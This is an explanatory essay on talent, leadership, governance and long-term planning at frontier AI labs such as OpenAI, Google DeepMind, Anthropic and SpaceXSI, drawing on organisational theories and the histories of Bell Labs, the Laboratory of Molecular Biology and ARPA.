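# Talent, Leadership, Governance and Long-Term Planning in Frontier AI Labs

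## What a frontier AI lab needs, and how its success can be judged

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the day. Such a model is a program whose abilities come from fitting billions of internal numbers to large amounts of data, rather than from rules that programmers write by hand. OpenAI's GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020 but is far behind it now, so a lab that stops training new models soon stops being a frontier lab, even if its old products still sell. The definition excludes companies that build products on other people's models. It also excludes nearly all university groups, because they cannot pay for the largest training runs.

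A frontier AI "lab" can be a large organization. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees and Google DeepMind had roughly 6,000 in 2025, and both sell products as well as doing research. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. Google DeepMind and SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, belong to larger companies.

| Lab | Founded | Owner or legal form | Head, December 2026 |
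|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Public benefit corporation; Microsoft holds 23.3%, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation 22.5%, employees and other investors the rest | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; merged with Google Brain in 2023 | Subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
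| SpaceXSI | 2023, as xAI | Division of SpaceX | Elon Musk, as chief executive of SpaceX |

Altman appeared on stage as OpenAI's chief executive at an Amazon conference at the start of December, according to Moore's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026). Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind in August from its co-founder Demis Hassabis, who became chairman, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). It is less clear who runs SpaceXSI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and Musk announced the unit's present name in October, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). An organisation chart in Wayt's *SpaceX and xAI* (2026) showed the SpaceX executive Michael Nicolls in charge of the unit in May, but Musk plainly directs much of its work himself. Meta and several Chinese companies,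 including DeepSeek, also train large models.

### Researchers, computing power and money

Computing power is the easiest of a lab's needs to put a price on. Labs train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips installed by the tens of thousands in data centres. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for the use of about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $8,400 per chip per month, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of *New York Times* reporting. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are larger, worth up to $120.5 billion according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's total 2026 revenue of about $50 billion.

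A lab therefore needs a great deal of money before a model earns anything. Even with money, it cannot always get computing power when it needs it. In a July 2026 interview, Altman named chips and electricity as OpenAI's main physical bottlenecks and admitted that the company had badly underestimated how much computing power it would want (summarised in Chinese in 茄子, 2026, *奥尔特曼最新访谈*).

Experienced researchers are scarce for a different reason. Few people have led a large training run, and much of what they learned from it is never published. Such a run can occupy a data centre for months, and a poor decision at the start may come to light only after much of the budget has been spent. A lab without this experience has to hire people who have it or wait while its own staff acquire it.

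Meeting one of the three needs helps a lab meet the others. Investors pay for chips because they believe in the researchers, and researchers go where they will have chips. But a lab can have plenty of two and still struggle. Musk's companies built Colossus, a very large data centre in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024, and he says they have since added more than a million AI chips. Even so, in November 2026 he told employees that their models trailed those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

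### Four meanings of success

People who call a lab successful may mean that it has survived, is at the technical frontier, has made important discoveries, or has kept to its announced mission. These achievements often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

SpaceXSI is a case of survival without technical leadership. The unit now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, largely by renting computing power to competitors. In August Musk briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he has pressed technical staff to watch revenue per GPU more closely than scores on technical tests. In September the company closed an AI tutoring programme and disbanded the team behind its image and video tools. SpaceX cannot train its own models on the chips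 it rents to Anthropic, so pursuing commercial success makes technical success harder. The rental income is also less secure than the headline sums suggest. Anthropic's contracts run to 2029, but after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

Google Brain had the opposite fate. Google formed this research team in 2011, and for a decade it was among the strongest in the world. It produced TensorFlow, software that outside programmers used widely to build their own neural networks, and its members helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models. In April 2023 Google merged the team with DeepMind. Google Brain lost its name and separate management, but many of its people and most of its know-how carried on in the merged lab. At xAI, by contrast, almost the entire founding team left,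 while the data centres and the Grok chatbot remained. A study's conclusions about why laboratories survive will depend on whether it counts a merger as the end of a laboratory.

Making an important discovery doesn't guarantee a lab a place at the frontier either. Google's researchers developed the Transformer in 2017, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which reached a million users in five days. Altman said in the July interview that Google should have won the race given its head start. Hassabis's lab is a smaller example. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but in August 2026, as Nolan reported, the lab's next flagship model was months behind its June target. The delay is weak evidence of decline (Google's Gemini 4 was public by December), but it shows that a prize for past work is a poor guide to a lab's current standing.

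A lab can stay faithful to its mission without being at the frontier, as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle has. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in 2014 as a non-profit to do AI research for the common good. It is still a non-profit with that purpose, but its models do not compete with those of the labs in the table. Google is an example of the opposite. In February 2025 Alphabet removed the guidelines in its AI principles that had ruled out applications likely to cause harm, and its technical position did not visibly weaken.

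Mission is the hardest of these to score, because an organisation writes its own mission and can usually rewrite it. A lab that changes its charter may follow the new text and still depart from what its early staff signed up for. Technical standing is easier to measure but lasts only a few months at a time. Prizes for discovery can come years after the work, and by then the people who earned them may work elsewhere. John Jumper, who shared the AlphaFold prize, has left Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

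### Four things that might keep a lab going

Some research organisations do leading work for decades, while others with comparable budgets fade. Four possible explanations recur in the literature and in the labs' own accounts: the successful ones keep their people, keep their leaders, have sound rules about control, or plan far ahead.

Retention, or keeping skilled staff, is usually measured by the retention rate, the share of a group of employees still at the organisation after a stated time. For the eleven people who founded xAI with Musk, the rate after about three years was zero. The last two left in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). One of them, Manuel Kroiss, had led pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. A company may lose every founder while most of its engineers stay, so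 this rate does not show how well xAI retained its workforce as a whole.

Labs pay their staff partly in shares. A share is a fraction of the ownership of a company, usually with a vote attached. Vesting is the schedule by which an employee comes to own promised shares. Someone promised 4,800 shares vesting evenly over four years who leaves after two keeps 2,400 and forfeits the rest, so vesting gives employees a reason to stay until a certain date. A stock-market listing allows the general public to buy and sell a company's shares on an exchange. Employees can then turn their shares into cash much more easily, which may give them enough money to leave.

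Leadership continuity is how long the same people, or successors they have prepared, run the organisation. Governance is the set of rules about who controls it, such as who appoints the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive and who must consent to a change of mission. The two are hard to separate in practice. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and did so on 17 November 2023, but he was back on 22 November after employees and investors put pressure on the board.

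The last factor is long-horizon planning, which covers multi-year research programmes and purchase commitments (contracts to buy or lease resources such as computing power in future years). It is harder to recognise than it sounds. Altman said in July that OpenAI had given up Sora, its video generator, to put people and chips into coding agents (programs that carry out software tasks by themselves), and that it had likewise dropped robotics when work on GPT-3 began. This could be called a failure to plan, or a long-term plan that required the company to abandon projects that were going well. Going public can also shorten a company's planning horizon. SpaceX has had to show investors a profit since it listed in June 2026, which IT之家 gives as part of the reason for its turn towards renting out chips.

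### Telling causes from effects

If the most admired labs turn out to have loyal staff and long-serving heads, the conclusion that loyalty and long service made them great could still be wrong in two standard ways.

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons only from organisations that lasted or became famous. If a hundred young labs each staked all their money on a single idea, and five became famous while the rest closed, a writer who interviewed only the heads of the five might credit their success to commitment. The other ninety-five were just as committed. The remedy, which is tedious and expensive, is to list the organisations at the start, before anyone knows which will do well, and follow all of them. Altman attributed OpenAI's progress between 2016 and 2018 largely to luck and said that the company should not, by rights, have survived 2019 and 2020. Successful founders risk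 little by being modest, so the remark proves little about OpenAI. If it is even half true, however, a lab with the same people and plans could easily have failed, and nobody would now be studying its methods.

The other error, reverse causation, is to mistake an effect for a cause. Football clubs with long-serving managers tend to win more matches, but clubs also sack managers who lose, so long service is at least as surely a result of winning as a cause of it. Nearly every comparison of AI labs has the same problem, because employees have good reason to stay at a lab whose models lead and whose shares are rising, and boards rarely dismiss the head of a company that is doing well. At xAI, the models may have fallen behind because the founders left, or the founders may have seen the models falling behind and taken better offers. Musk's own explanation suggests a third possibility, a common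 cause. He wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around", as Fortune (2026) reported, and a badly built company might both produce weaker models and lose its people. The departures and the technical troubles overlapped for months, so their timing does not show which explanation is right.

Researchers cannot run the ideal experiment, which would take two hundred identical labs, remove the chief scientist from a randomly chosen half, and wait ten years. They can sometimes use a natural experiment instead, an event outside their control that changes one factor almost at random. The American draft lottery of December 1969 is a clear example. Comparing the later earnings of men who volunteer for the army with those of men who do not reveals little about how military service affects pay, because the two groups also differ in schooling, health and prospects. For the Vietnam War,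 however, the government drew birthdays at random to decide whom to call up first. Men whose birthdays were drawn early were on average no different from men whose birthdays were drawn late. Economists could therefore compare everyone in the first group with everyone in the second, whether or not they served, and attribute any later gap in earnings to the draft.

For research organisations, the nearest equivalent to the jar is usually a misfortune, such as a scientist's sudden death in an accident. A scientist who resigns may have seen trouble coming, but one who dies in an accident did not choose when to leave, so any later fall in colleagues' output is much more likely to be the result of the loss than its cause. A lab can use such cases to estimate roughly how losing one colleague affects those who remain, but that is still some way from knowing what happens when eleven founders leave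 over three years, several of them perhaps for competitors.

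## Theories of why research organisations last or decline

Organisations learn from results, and familiar work produces results sooner and more clearly than new work. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organisation theorist James March (1991) based a theory of decline on this difference. Exploration means trying approaches of unknown value, and exploitation means refining those already known to work. A lab that only explores collects half-developed ideas and never gets good at any, while one that only exploits gets steadily better at a method that may be second-rate.

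March expected most organisations to drift towards exploiting familiar methods. Each success with a familiar method makes the staff better at it, so they are more likely to succeed with it again. The alternative looks worse by comparison because nobody has practised it. For a frontier AI lab, the familiar method might be enlarging its current model design, and the alternative might be a different design that would probably score worse for its first year or two.

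### Why some turnover can help

March used a computer simulation to look for remedies. It models an organisation of fifty people trying to get thirty yes-or-no facts right, none of which anyone can observe directly. The members start with random beliefs, and the organisation starts with no official view. In each period, members may adopt the official view wherever they disagree with it, while the organisation moves its official view towards the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. Eventually everyone agrees, correctly or not, and learning stops. The official view ends up most accurate when the organisation learns quickly from its members and they adopt its views slowly, because it can learn only from people who still disagree with it.

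He then let members leave at random and replaced them with newcomers whose beliefs were also random. This lowered the average member's knowledge, because newcomers tended to know less than the people they replaced. But when members adopted the official view quickly, moderate turnover made that view more accurate, because a few newcomers happened to be right where everyone else was wrong. Turnover only reduced the organisation's knowledge when members adopted the view slowly, since there was already enough disagreement.

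Turnover mattered most when the facts changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every period. With a fixed membership, the official view improved for a while and then decayed until it was no more accurate than random guessing. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving per period, the official view stayed moderately accurate throughout.

That 10% can't be used to set a lab's annual turnover, because the simulation's periods don't correspond to months or years. March also left out most of the harm a departure can do. In his model, people who leave take nothing to a competitor, and their former colleagues work just as well without them. He noted that the benefit shrinks if an organisation recruits people who already share its views, so AI labs that hire mainly from one another may gain less from turnover than the simulation suggests.

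The same paper also shows that a lab racing a single competitor can improve its chance of winning only by raising its average performance. Against many competitors, it can also do so by making its results more variable, even if its average falls somewhat, because only an exceptional result will come first. More variable results also make the lab more likely to come last, so a lab that wants to lead the field should take more risks than one that mainly wants to survive.

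### Paying people to try uncertain things

A lab's employees may not explore new methods even when their managers want them to. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso asked what contract would lead employees to explore. In his model, an employee can use a known method, try a new one or do very little, and the employer sees only whether each period ends in success or failure.

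Suppose a known method has a 0.5 chance of success each year, and a new one starts at 0.4. If the new method succeeds in the first year, its chance rises to 0.7. If it fails, its chance falls to 0.2 and the lab goes back to the known method. A lab that tries the new method first therefore expects 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58 successes in the second year.

| Expected successes | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Two-year total | Three-year total |
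|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known method | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Exploring | 0.40 | 0.58 | at least 0.58 | 0.98 | at least 1.56 |

The third-year figure is a minimum because the lab may learn something more in the second year. Exploring does slightly worse than the known method over two years and better over three. If *k* is the known method's chance of success, *n* is the new method's chance at the start and *s* is its chance after one success, Manso's condition for exploring over two years simplifies to *n* ≥ *k* / (1 + *s* − *k*). In this example the threshold is about 0.417, just above the new method's starting chance of 0.4. The threshold falls to about 0.357 over three years and about 0.18 over ten. A larger team has a similar effect to a longer horizon, since every member can use what one of them discovers.

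An annual review can remove the gain. Suppose the lab pays researchers for each success and, at the first review, dismisses anyone who has failed. A researcher who uses the known method can expect 0.5 successes in the first year and an even chance of staying for two more years worth 1.0, which makes 1.00 in all. One who tries the new method can expect 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.96. A sensible researcher plays safe, and the lab gets 1.50 successes instead of 1.56. (An equally strict second review would bring the two methods roughly level, because the known method often fails too. The damage comes from judging the new method in its first year.)

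Manso's best contract for exploration pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure, but not for an early success alone. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. A bonus for early success would reward people for using the known method, which is more likely to succeed early.

Sometimes the cheapest contract even pays for failure. In the example, a first-year failure is 1.2 times as likely under the new method as under the known one (0.6 against 0.5), while two successes in a row are only 1.12 times as likely (0.28 against 0.25), so an early failure is better evidence than two successes that the researcher tried the new method. If the new method also takes enough extra effort, the employer should reward that failure and add a large payment for later success so that the researcher cannot profit by idling.

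Employees have to believe such promises. Manso found that a series of short contracts makes exploration more expensive to obtain and in some cases impossible. Tenure, severance pay, share options that vest late and a reputation for tolerating failure can all make the promise credible, though reputations take time to build. Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the team would not be accepted if it had too many failures.

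However, job security can also lead people to do too little. The threat of dismissal helps when that is the main risk, but hurts when the main risk is that people will be too cautious. A laboratory experiment supported Manso's central prediction, but an employer who cannot tell idleness from bad luck will still find the contract hard to write.

### Work that is hard to measure

Most researchers have several duties, and a lab can measure only some of them well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill children for the test.

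Opponents of bonuses based on test scores can be right even if the scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. People have limited attention, so when one task earns a bonus, they give up some of that money by spending time on other tasks. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus should be, and in some cases the employer should pay a fixed salary. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is probably truer of researchers than of most employees.

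A frontier lab can find out a model's score on a standard test, or its own revenue per chip, much more easily than it can judge whether someone recorded a failed training run properly or spent six months ruling out a bad idea. On this theory, Musk's pressure on SpaceXSI staff to watch revenue per GPU would draw effort away from the work that is harder to judge, even if everyone responded in good faith.

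Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs so that some people do the measurable tasks under strong incentives and others do the rest under weaker ones. A lab could pay bonuses to product engineers and fixed salaries to researchers on long-term projects. Dividing the work this way is harder within a large training run, where the person tuning the model for next month's launch may also be the one who notices a problem with the data.

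### Firms whose main assets can walk out

The owners of a firm that depends on its employees' skills cannot lock a disobedient manager out of its main assets the way the owners of a steel mill can. In 1994, according to Chicago Booth's *The Governance of the New Enterprise*, fund managers with 30% of the shares in the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi opposed a generous package of share options for its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, several executives followed, and the agency they founded soon won many important accounts from the old one.

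In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), the Chicago economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued that an employer can often bind people more effectively by giving them access to a critical resource, such as an idea or a group of clients, than by giving them ownership. Access is valuable mainly to employees who specialise in using the resource, but access also allows them to copy the resource.

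*The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2000) illustrates the danger of employees leaving with a firm's technique to compete against it. In its example, a watchmaker has a superior technique and two assistants, in a town with room for only one workshop. Each person can produce one unit of output with her technique, or 0.75 units with a stolen version of it. If both assistants report to her, one who deserts must work alone and fails, because he produces 0.75 units to her one. If the junior assistant reports to the senior one, the two leave together, produce 1.5 units and put her out of business. The junior follows because he has learned to work only with his immediate boss. This kind of know-how, which is useful only while particular people keep working together, is team-specific capital.

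Their historical example is Intel. Robert Noyce was general manager of Fairchild Semiconductor and Gordon Moore its head of research when they left to start Intel. Shortly before they left, a scientist in Moore's department had discovered a new way of making memory chips, which became important to Intel's planned products. Noyce and Moore had more access to Fairchild's inventions than anyone else.

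Outside finance makes such exits easier. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) observed that a team able to raise its own money no longer needs its employer's equipment. Rajan and Zingales suggested that companies give employees late-vesting shares as "glue" and innovate so fast that what departing employees know is soon out of date. They also wanted companies to disclose how well they retain key employees.

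Because chips are expensive, an AI lab should be able to keep its staff more easily than an advertising agency can, unless investors buy chips for people who leave. xAI's control of its data centres was not enough to keep its founders.

### Why organisations resist change

An organisation that keeps its people may still need to change what they do. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations resist such change and that attempting it can cause them to fail. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. Reliability depends on routines that people repeat in much the same way, and those routines are hard to alter. Organisations with stable routines therefore survive more often, so over time most of the survivors resist change. Sociologists call this resistance structural inertia.

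The theory concerned four core features of an organisation: its mission, its form of authority and terms with its members, its basic technology, and its general marketing strategy. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll dropped this fixed list as unfounded and focused on how one change leads to others. When managers change a rule, units that followed the old rule may break the new one, and their corrections may force other units to adjust. At General Motors, which began to decentralise in 1920, Alfred Sloan recalled that nobody could deduce from the plan exactly which decisions the divisions would keep. The company then had to change its product policy, coordination and finance as well.

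While people reorganise, they miss opportunities, the organisation's resources shrink, and its risk of closing rises. The danger is greatest where units depend closely on one another and respond slowly. Frontier labs meet at least the first condition, since their data, chip, training and product teams often work on the same model. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) also concludes that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organisations rises over time. These results are deduced from assumptions and do not measure the size of the danger. Studies that follow startups give a more direct test.

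### Where the theories disagree

March's theory differs most plainly from Rajan and Zingales's on turnover. In March's model, the people who leave are a random sample and have no further effect on the organisation. In Rajan and Zingales's, they are the people with the most access, and they take their teams with them and compete. A lab that loses a tenth of its staff, spread across every rank, might gain from the newcomers' ideas, while a lab that loses the same number as three complete research groups might never recover. The overall retention rate would be the same in both cases, so a better test is how the remaining staff fare. Their work should suffer if team-specific capital is important, whereas the lab's methods should eventually improve if it had become too uniform.

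Late vesting is useful in Manso's theory because it rewards long-term success, and in Rajan and Zingales's because it prevents people from leaving with the firm's ideas. March's simulation suggests a drawback, since late vesting may keep researchers at an organisation long after they have come to agree with everyone around them.

The theories conflict even more sharply over new leaders. If March's reasoning applies to leaders, an outsider may bring beliefs that the organisation lacks, which matters most when the field is changing quickly. Hannan and Freeman's argument implies that an outsider who acts on those beliefs by changing the mission or the technology puts the organisation at risk. Manso's argument suggests that the reason the previous leader left also matters. A board that dismisses a chief executive after an early failure teaches the next one to be cautious, so Manso defends arrangements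 that make managers hard to remove. Those arrangements can also protect a leader whose approach stopped working years ago.

Promoting an insider reduces both the risks and the benefits of changing leaders. Koray Kavukcuoglu, for example, had worked at DeepMind for more than a decade before he became its head. If he keeps the lab's mission, lines of authority and technical approach, the theory of inertia predicts little disruption, and March's theory predicts few new ideas for much the same reason.

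## Histories of four research organisations: Bell Labs, Xerox PARC, the Laboratory of Molecular Biology and ARPA

Four research organisations come up repeatedly in writing about how to run a laboratory. Bell Labs invented the transistor. Scientists at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, worked out the structures of proteins. The computing office of ARPA, an agency of the US Defense Department, paid for the network that grew into the internet, and Xerox PARC in California built a personal computer with windows and a mouse in 1973. The four are a useful first check on the theories because they differed so much in how long people stayed. Bell Labs and the Cambridge laboratory offered many scientists a whole career, ARPA expected its managers to leave after a few years, and PARC lost most of its best-known researchers within about fifteen years of opening.

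### Bell Labs and the telephone bill

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, set up Bell Labs in 1925 to do its research and development. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, by the journalist Gertner (2026), puts its staff at about 15,000 in the late 1960s and 25,000 in the early 1980s. Most of the work was designing equipment, and about a tenth of the resources went to research not aimed at any specific short-term benefit.

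The money for that tenth came largely from telephone bills, according to *Effects of Deregulation and Divestiture on Research*, a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Each local telephone company in AT&T's group paid its parent up to 2.5% of its revenue for central services, and about 30% of those payments went to research. A company with annual revenue of $1 billion therefore contributed up to $7.5 million a year to research. It had little say over the projects and could not stop paying. State regulators approved the levy, as the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) explains, so the research budget did not depend on the sales of any product. Western Electric, the group's manufacturer, paid separately for the design of specific equipment, and in 1982 these payments made up 54% of the Labs' budget.

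This income made very long projects possible. Bell Labs engineers first described a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s. Regulation caused some of the delay, but a monopolist also has little reason to hurry. The National Research Council notes that the telephone companies adopted some of the Labs' inventions very slowly or never.

Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became director of research at Bell Labs in 1936 and president in 1951, divided the Labs' work into three parts. Research and the early development of new devices had no schedule, because nobody could predict when they would succeed. Systems engineers, about 10% of the technical staff, decided what new equipment the network needed and whether anyone yet knew enough to build it. Development engineers then worked to a strict timetable. Kelly described this organisation in the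 *Proceedings of the Royal Society* in 1950, and *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975), a memoir by a colleague, quotes his writings at length.

The Nike anti-aircraft missile was Kelly's example of how this should work. The systems engineers found that the Labs had all the necessary knowledge except in one area of radar, and the Labs did not start the project until researchers had filled that gap. Kelly had seen other military programmes mix research with development, probably to save time, and he thought this had slowed them down.

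Kelly also took care over how research would reach manufacture. In 1943 he outlined a plan for branch laboratories at Western Electric's factories, where engineers could finish a design beside the people who would make it. After the transistor was invented in December 1947, the Labs formed a separate group to learn how to design and make transistors for practical use, which left the scientists free to continue their research. Gertner thinks the Labs' "ultimate secret" may have been this connection to a large manufacturer and to a network that would use the results.

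Kelly did much of his best recruiting during the Depression, when few universities had jobs to offer. The Labs paid up to twice an academic salary, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Mother of Invention*, a 2012 review of Gertner's book on the Labs. Kelly recruited William Shockley, later a co-inventor of the transistor, who had to decide on the spot whether to accept. Scientists who joined had job security and excellent equipment, and did not have to teach or apply for grants.

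The Labs still lost important people. John Bardeen, another of the transistor's three inventors, left for the University of Illinois after becoming frustrated with Shockley. Kelly had been warned but never stepped in (PBS, 1999). Gordon Teal, who had found a way to improve the transistor's performance, joined the then small Texas Instruments in 1953, and Shockley left in 1956 to start his own company. Bell Labs remained a leader in its field for decades afterwards, so an organisation with thousands of staff and a secure income could evidently survive losing even these people.

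The departures also hurt AT&T less than they would have hurt an ordinary company. In January 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of every business except telecommunications and to license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone who asked. *Background on Bell Labs and impact on patents* (Jenkin, 2026) reproduces part of a study of Bell's patents that describes these terms. A former employee who made transistors for radios was therefore entering a market closed to AT&T. Frontier AI labs have no such protection, because people who leave them usually go to direct competitors.

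Kelly had spent more than thirty years in AT&T's group when he became president of Bell Labs. He pointed out that its first four presidents all had doctorates in science and had proved themselves in research. After the Second World War he demoted experienced managers so that younger researchers could lead new groups, and at least one of the veterans wept. He twice offered AT&T's president his resignation over a lack of funding, and got the money both times. Insiders can evidently also make drastic changes, which are the main danger of bringing in an outsider according to the theory of inertia. Pierce doubted that Kelly's design would work without leaders like him. He warned that under weaker leaders, research could easily drift away from the company's purpose, and systems engineers could lose touch with both the researchers and the factories.

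### After the 1984 break-up

The US government brought another antitrust case against AT&T in 1974. AT&T settled it in 1982 by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, whose payments for research ended in 1984. About 7,000 of the Labs' staff moved to other parts of the old group, leaving 18,000. From then on, research funding depended on a corporate decision each year.

Well-informed people disagreed about how the breakup of AT&T would affect research. *Research at Bell* (1984), from MIT's Research Program on Communications Policy, records a seminar that April at which Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate and the Labs' vice-president for research, said the Labs would remain very much the same. Irwin Dorros, from the laboratory that the local companies now shared, thought research had been better off before the breakup. OTA found no convincing evidence in economic theory or past studies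 that AT&T would innovate less, although it recognised that unstable funding could harm long-term work.

For about a decade the numbers supported Penzias's view. In *Bell system R&D activities* (1987), Noll found no major change in staffing or funding, though he was concerned about how stable the funding would be. His later count of researchers across all the former Bell companies was about 1,200 in 1981, 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001. The work itself changed sooner than the numbers did. Penzias told the seminar that the pace of research had quickened and that the Labs might patent discoveries before publishing them. During the 1990s managers cut back fundamental science in favour of projects that served business goals.

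AT&T split itself up again at the end of 1995, and most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, a new equipment maker. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*, written just before the millennium, described a "remarkable resurgence" at the Labs. The dotcom crash then destroyed most of Lucent's market value, and Nokia now owns the Labs.

Losing the levy probably did the most damage, because the levy had freed managers from defending research every year. But some of the decline might have come anyway, since many American companies that no court had broken up were also withdrawing from long-term research. Staff numbers were a poor early sign of the decline, because the former Bell companies employed more researchers thirteen years after the break-up than before it.

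### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) has had a similarly steady income from a public funder, Britain's Medical Research Council, which opened it in 1962. By the end of that year, four Nobel laureates worked there. In 2013 the council supplied more than 80% of the laboratory's money in five-year blocks, according to Pelham, then the director, in *Building for the future*. The block for 2012 to 2017 was almost £170 million, or about £34 million a year.

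The laboratory does not divide this money into fixed budgets for each research group, so it can move resources when an experiment succeeds unexpectedly. The groups share most of the equipment. The council reviews the whole laboratory every five years, and the next budget depends on the result, so each scientist has a reason to want colleagues to do well. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that people will neglect work that nobody can measure, such as helping the group next door. At the LMB nobody has to measure this help, because everyone shares in the reward for it. But the incentive is weak for any one person in a large laboratory, so habit and friendly pressure must account for much of the help.

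Max Perutz led the laboratory from 1962 to 1979 and established how it worked. He wanted a few people of good judgement to choose gifted scientists and then leave them alone, with as few committees and reports as possible. He called himself chairman rather than director and kept doing experiments. He also made sure the building had a canteen, because he believed laboratories often fail when their scientists never talk to one another.

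The LMB still hires mostly young scientists about to start their first group. It chooses them more for their ability than for their latest subject, although senior colleagues do steer them. When Greg Winter was a candidate for a permanent post in the mid-1980s, Fred Sanger suggested he apply his new methods to antibodies instead of enzymes. Winter's antibody work later transformed medicine and produced three successful companies. Security also attracts some established scientists. Venki Ramakrishnan moved from the United States because he thought finding the structure of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, would need long-term support. He shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2009.

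Perutz's successors, Sydney Brenner, Aaron Klug, Richard Henderson, Hugh Pelham and Jan Löwe, had all worked at the laboratory for years before becoming director. Pelham arrived in 1981 and was director for more than eleven years. As he prepared to step down, he wrote in FEBS Network's *The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB)* that the laboratory still kept "pretty much to the original model". It had moved to a new building, and the government was about to merge the Medical Research Council into a larger body, but the council's funding and the laboratory's methods had continued for 56 years.

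### A study of the LMB's management

Luka Gebel, Chander Velu and Antonio Vidal-Puig published a study of the laboratory in *Nature* in 2024. It grew out of a paper that Vidal-Puig, a Cambridge medical professor, had written for a business degree. The researchers read the LMB's archive, including outside assessments and the minutes of management meetings, and interviewed senior scientists inside and outside the laboratory.

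They attributed its success to a consistent way of managing science. King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024) lists five practices:

- The laboratory reviews projects every five years and may end them.
- Research teams are small and share resources.
- Managers judge a team partly by whether others in the laboratory take up its tools, as well as by its papers.
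- The laboratory promotes its own people.
- Permanent posts do not depend on strict publication targets.

According to *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs*, from Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, each group may request money for the equipment it wants, but managers give priority to equipment that several groups have requested. Groups therefore gain by finding neighbours with similar needs. Research groups make their own decisions about scientific resources, while an executive committee pays for major new technology.

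Henderson began working on cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules with a beam of electrons, in the 1970s and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2017. Pelham recalled that success had seemed pretty remote even ten years before he wrote, so the project must have come through several of the laboratory's five-yearly reviews without its main result. King's College London calls these reviews a "fail fast" approach, which fits this history poorly. In Manso's theory, early judgement discourages people from trying uncertain methods. Five years is a generous interval by that standard, but the reviewers' patience probably mattered as much.

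The *Nature* article also says of the laboratory's discoveries that "none of these discoveries was serendipitous" (quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School, *How Cambridge collaboration spurs breakthroughs*, 2024). Pelham, who ran the laboratory, wrote that some of the greatest discoveries come from unexpected angles. The two views are compatible if good management increases the number of lucky accidents that people notice. An archive can show that managers intended this, but not how much difference it made.

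A larger weakness of the study is that it looked at only one laboratory. The Medical Research Council has funded many other units, and without records from those that did less well, nobody can tell whether they followed the same practices. James Watson and Francis Crick also found the structure of DNA in 1953, nine years before the LMB opened, and Perutz, Kendrew and Sanger had done their first prize-winning work by the time it opened. So an unusually gifted group may have created both the discoveries and the practices.

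### ARPA's short terms

ARPA, founded in 1958 and now called DARPA, has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers choose researchers in universities and companies, fund them and follow their progress. The agency expects programme managers to leave, usually after three to five years. New managers bring new ideas, and nobody can spend a whole career defending an old programme. March's simulation gives a reason to expect this turnover to help, provided that the newcomers think differently from the people they replace.

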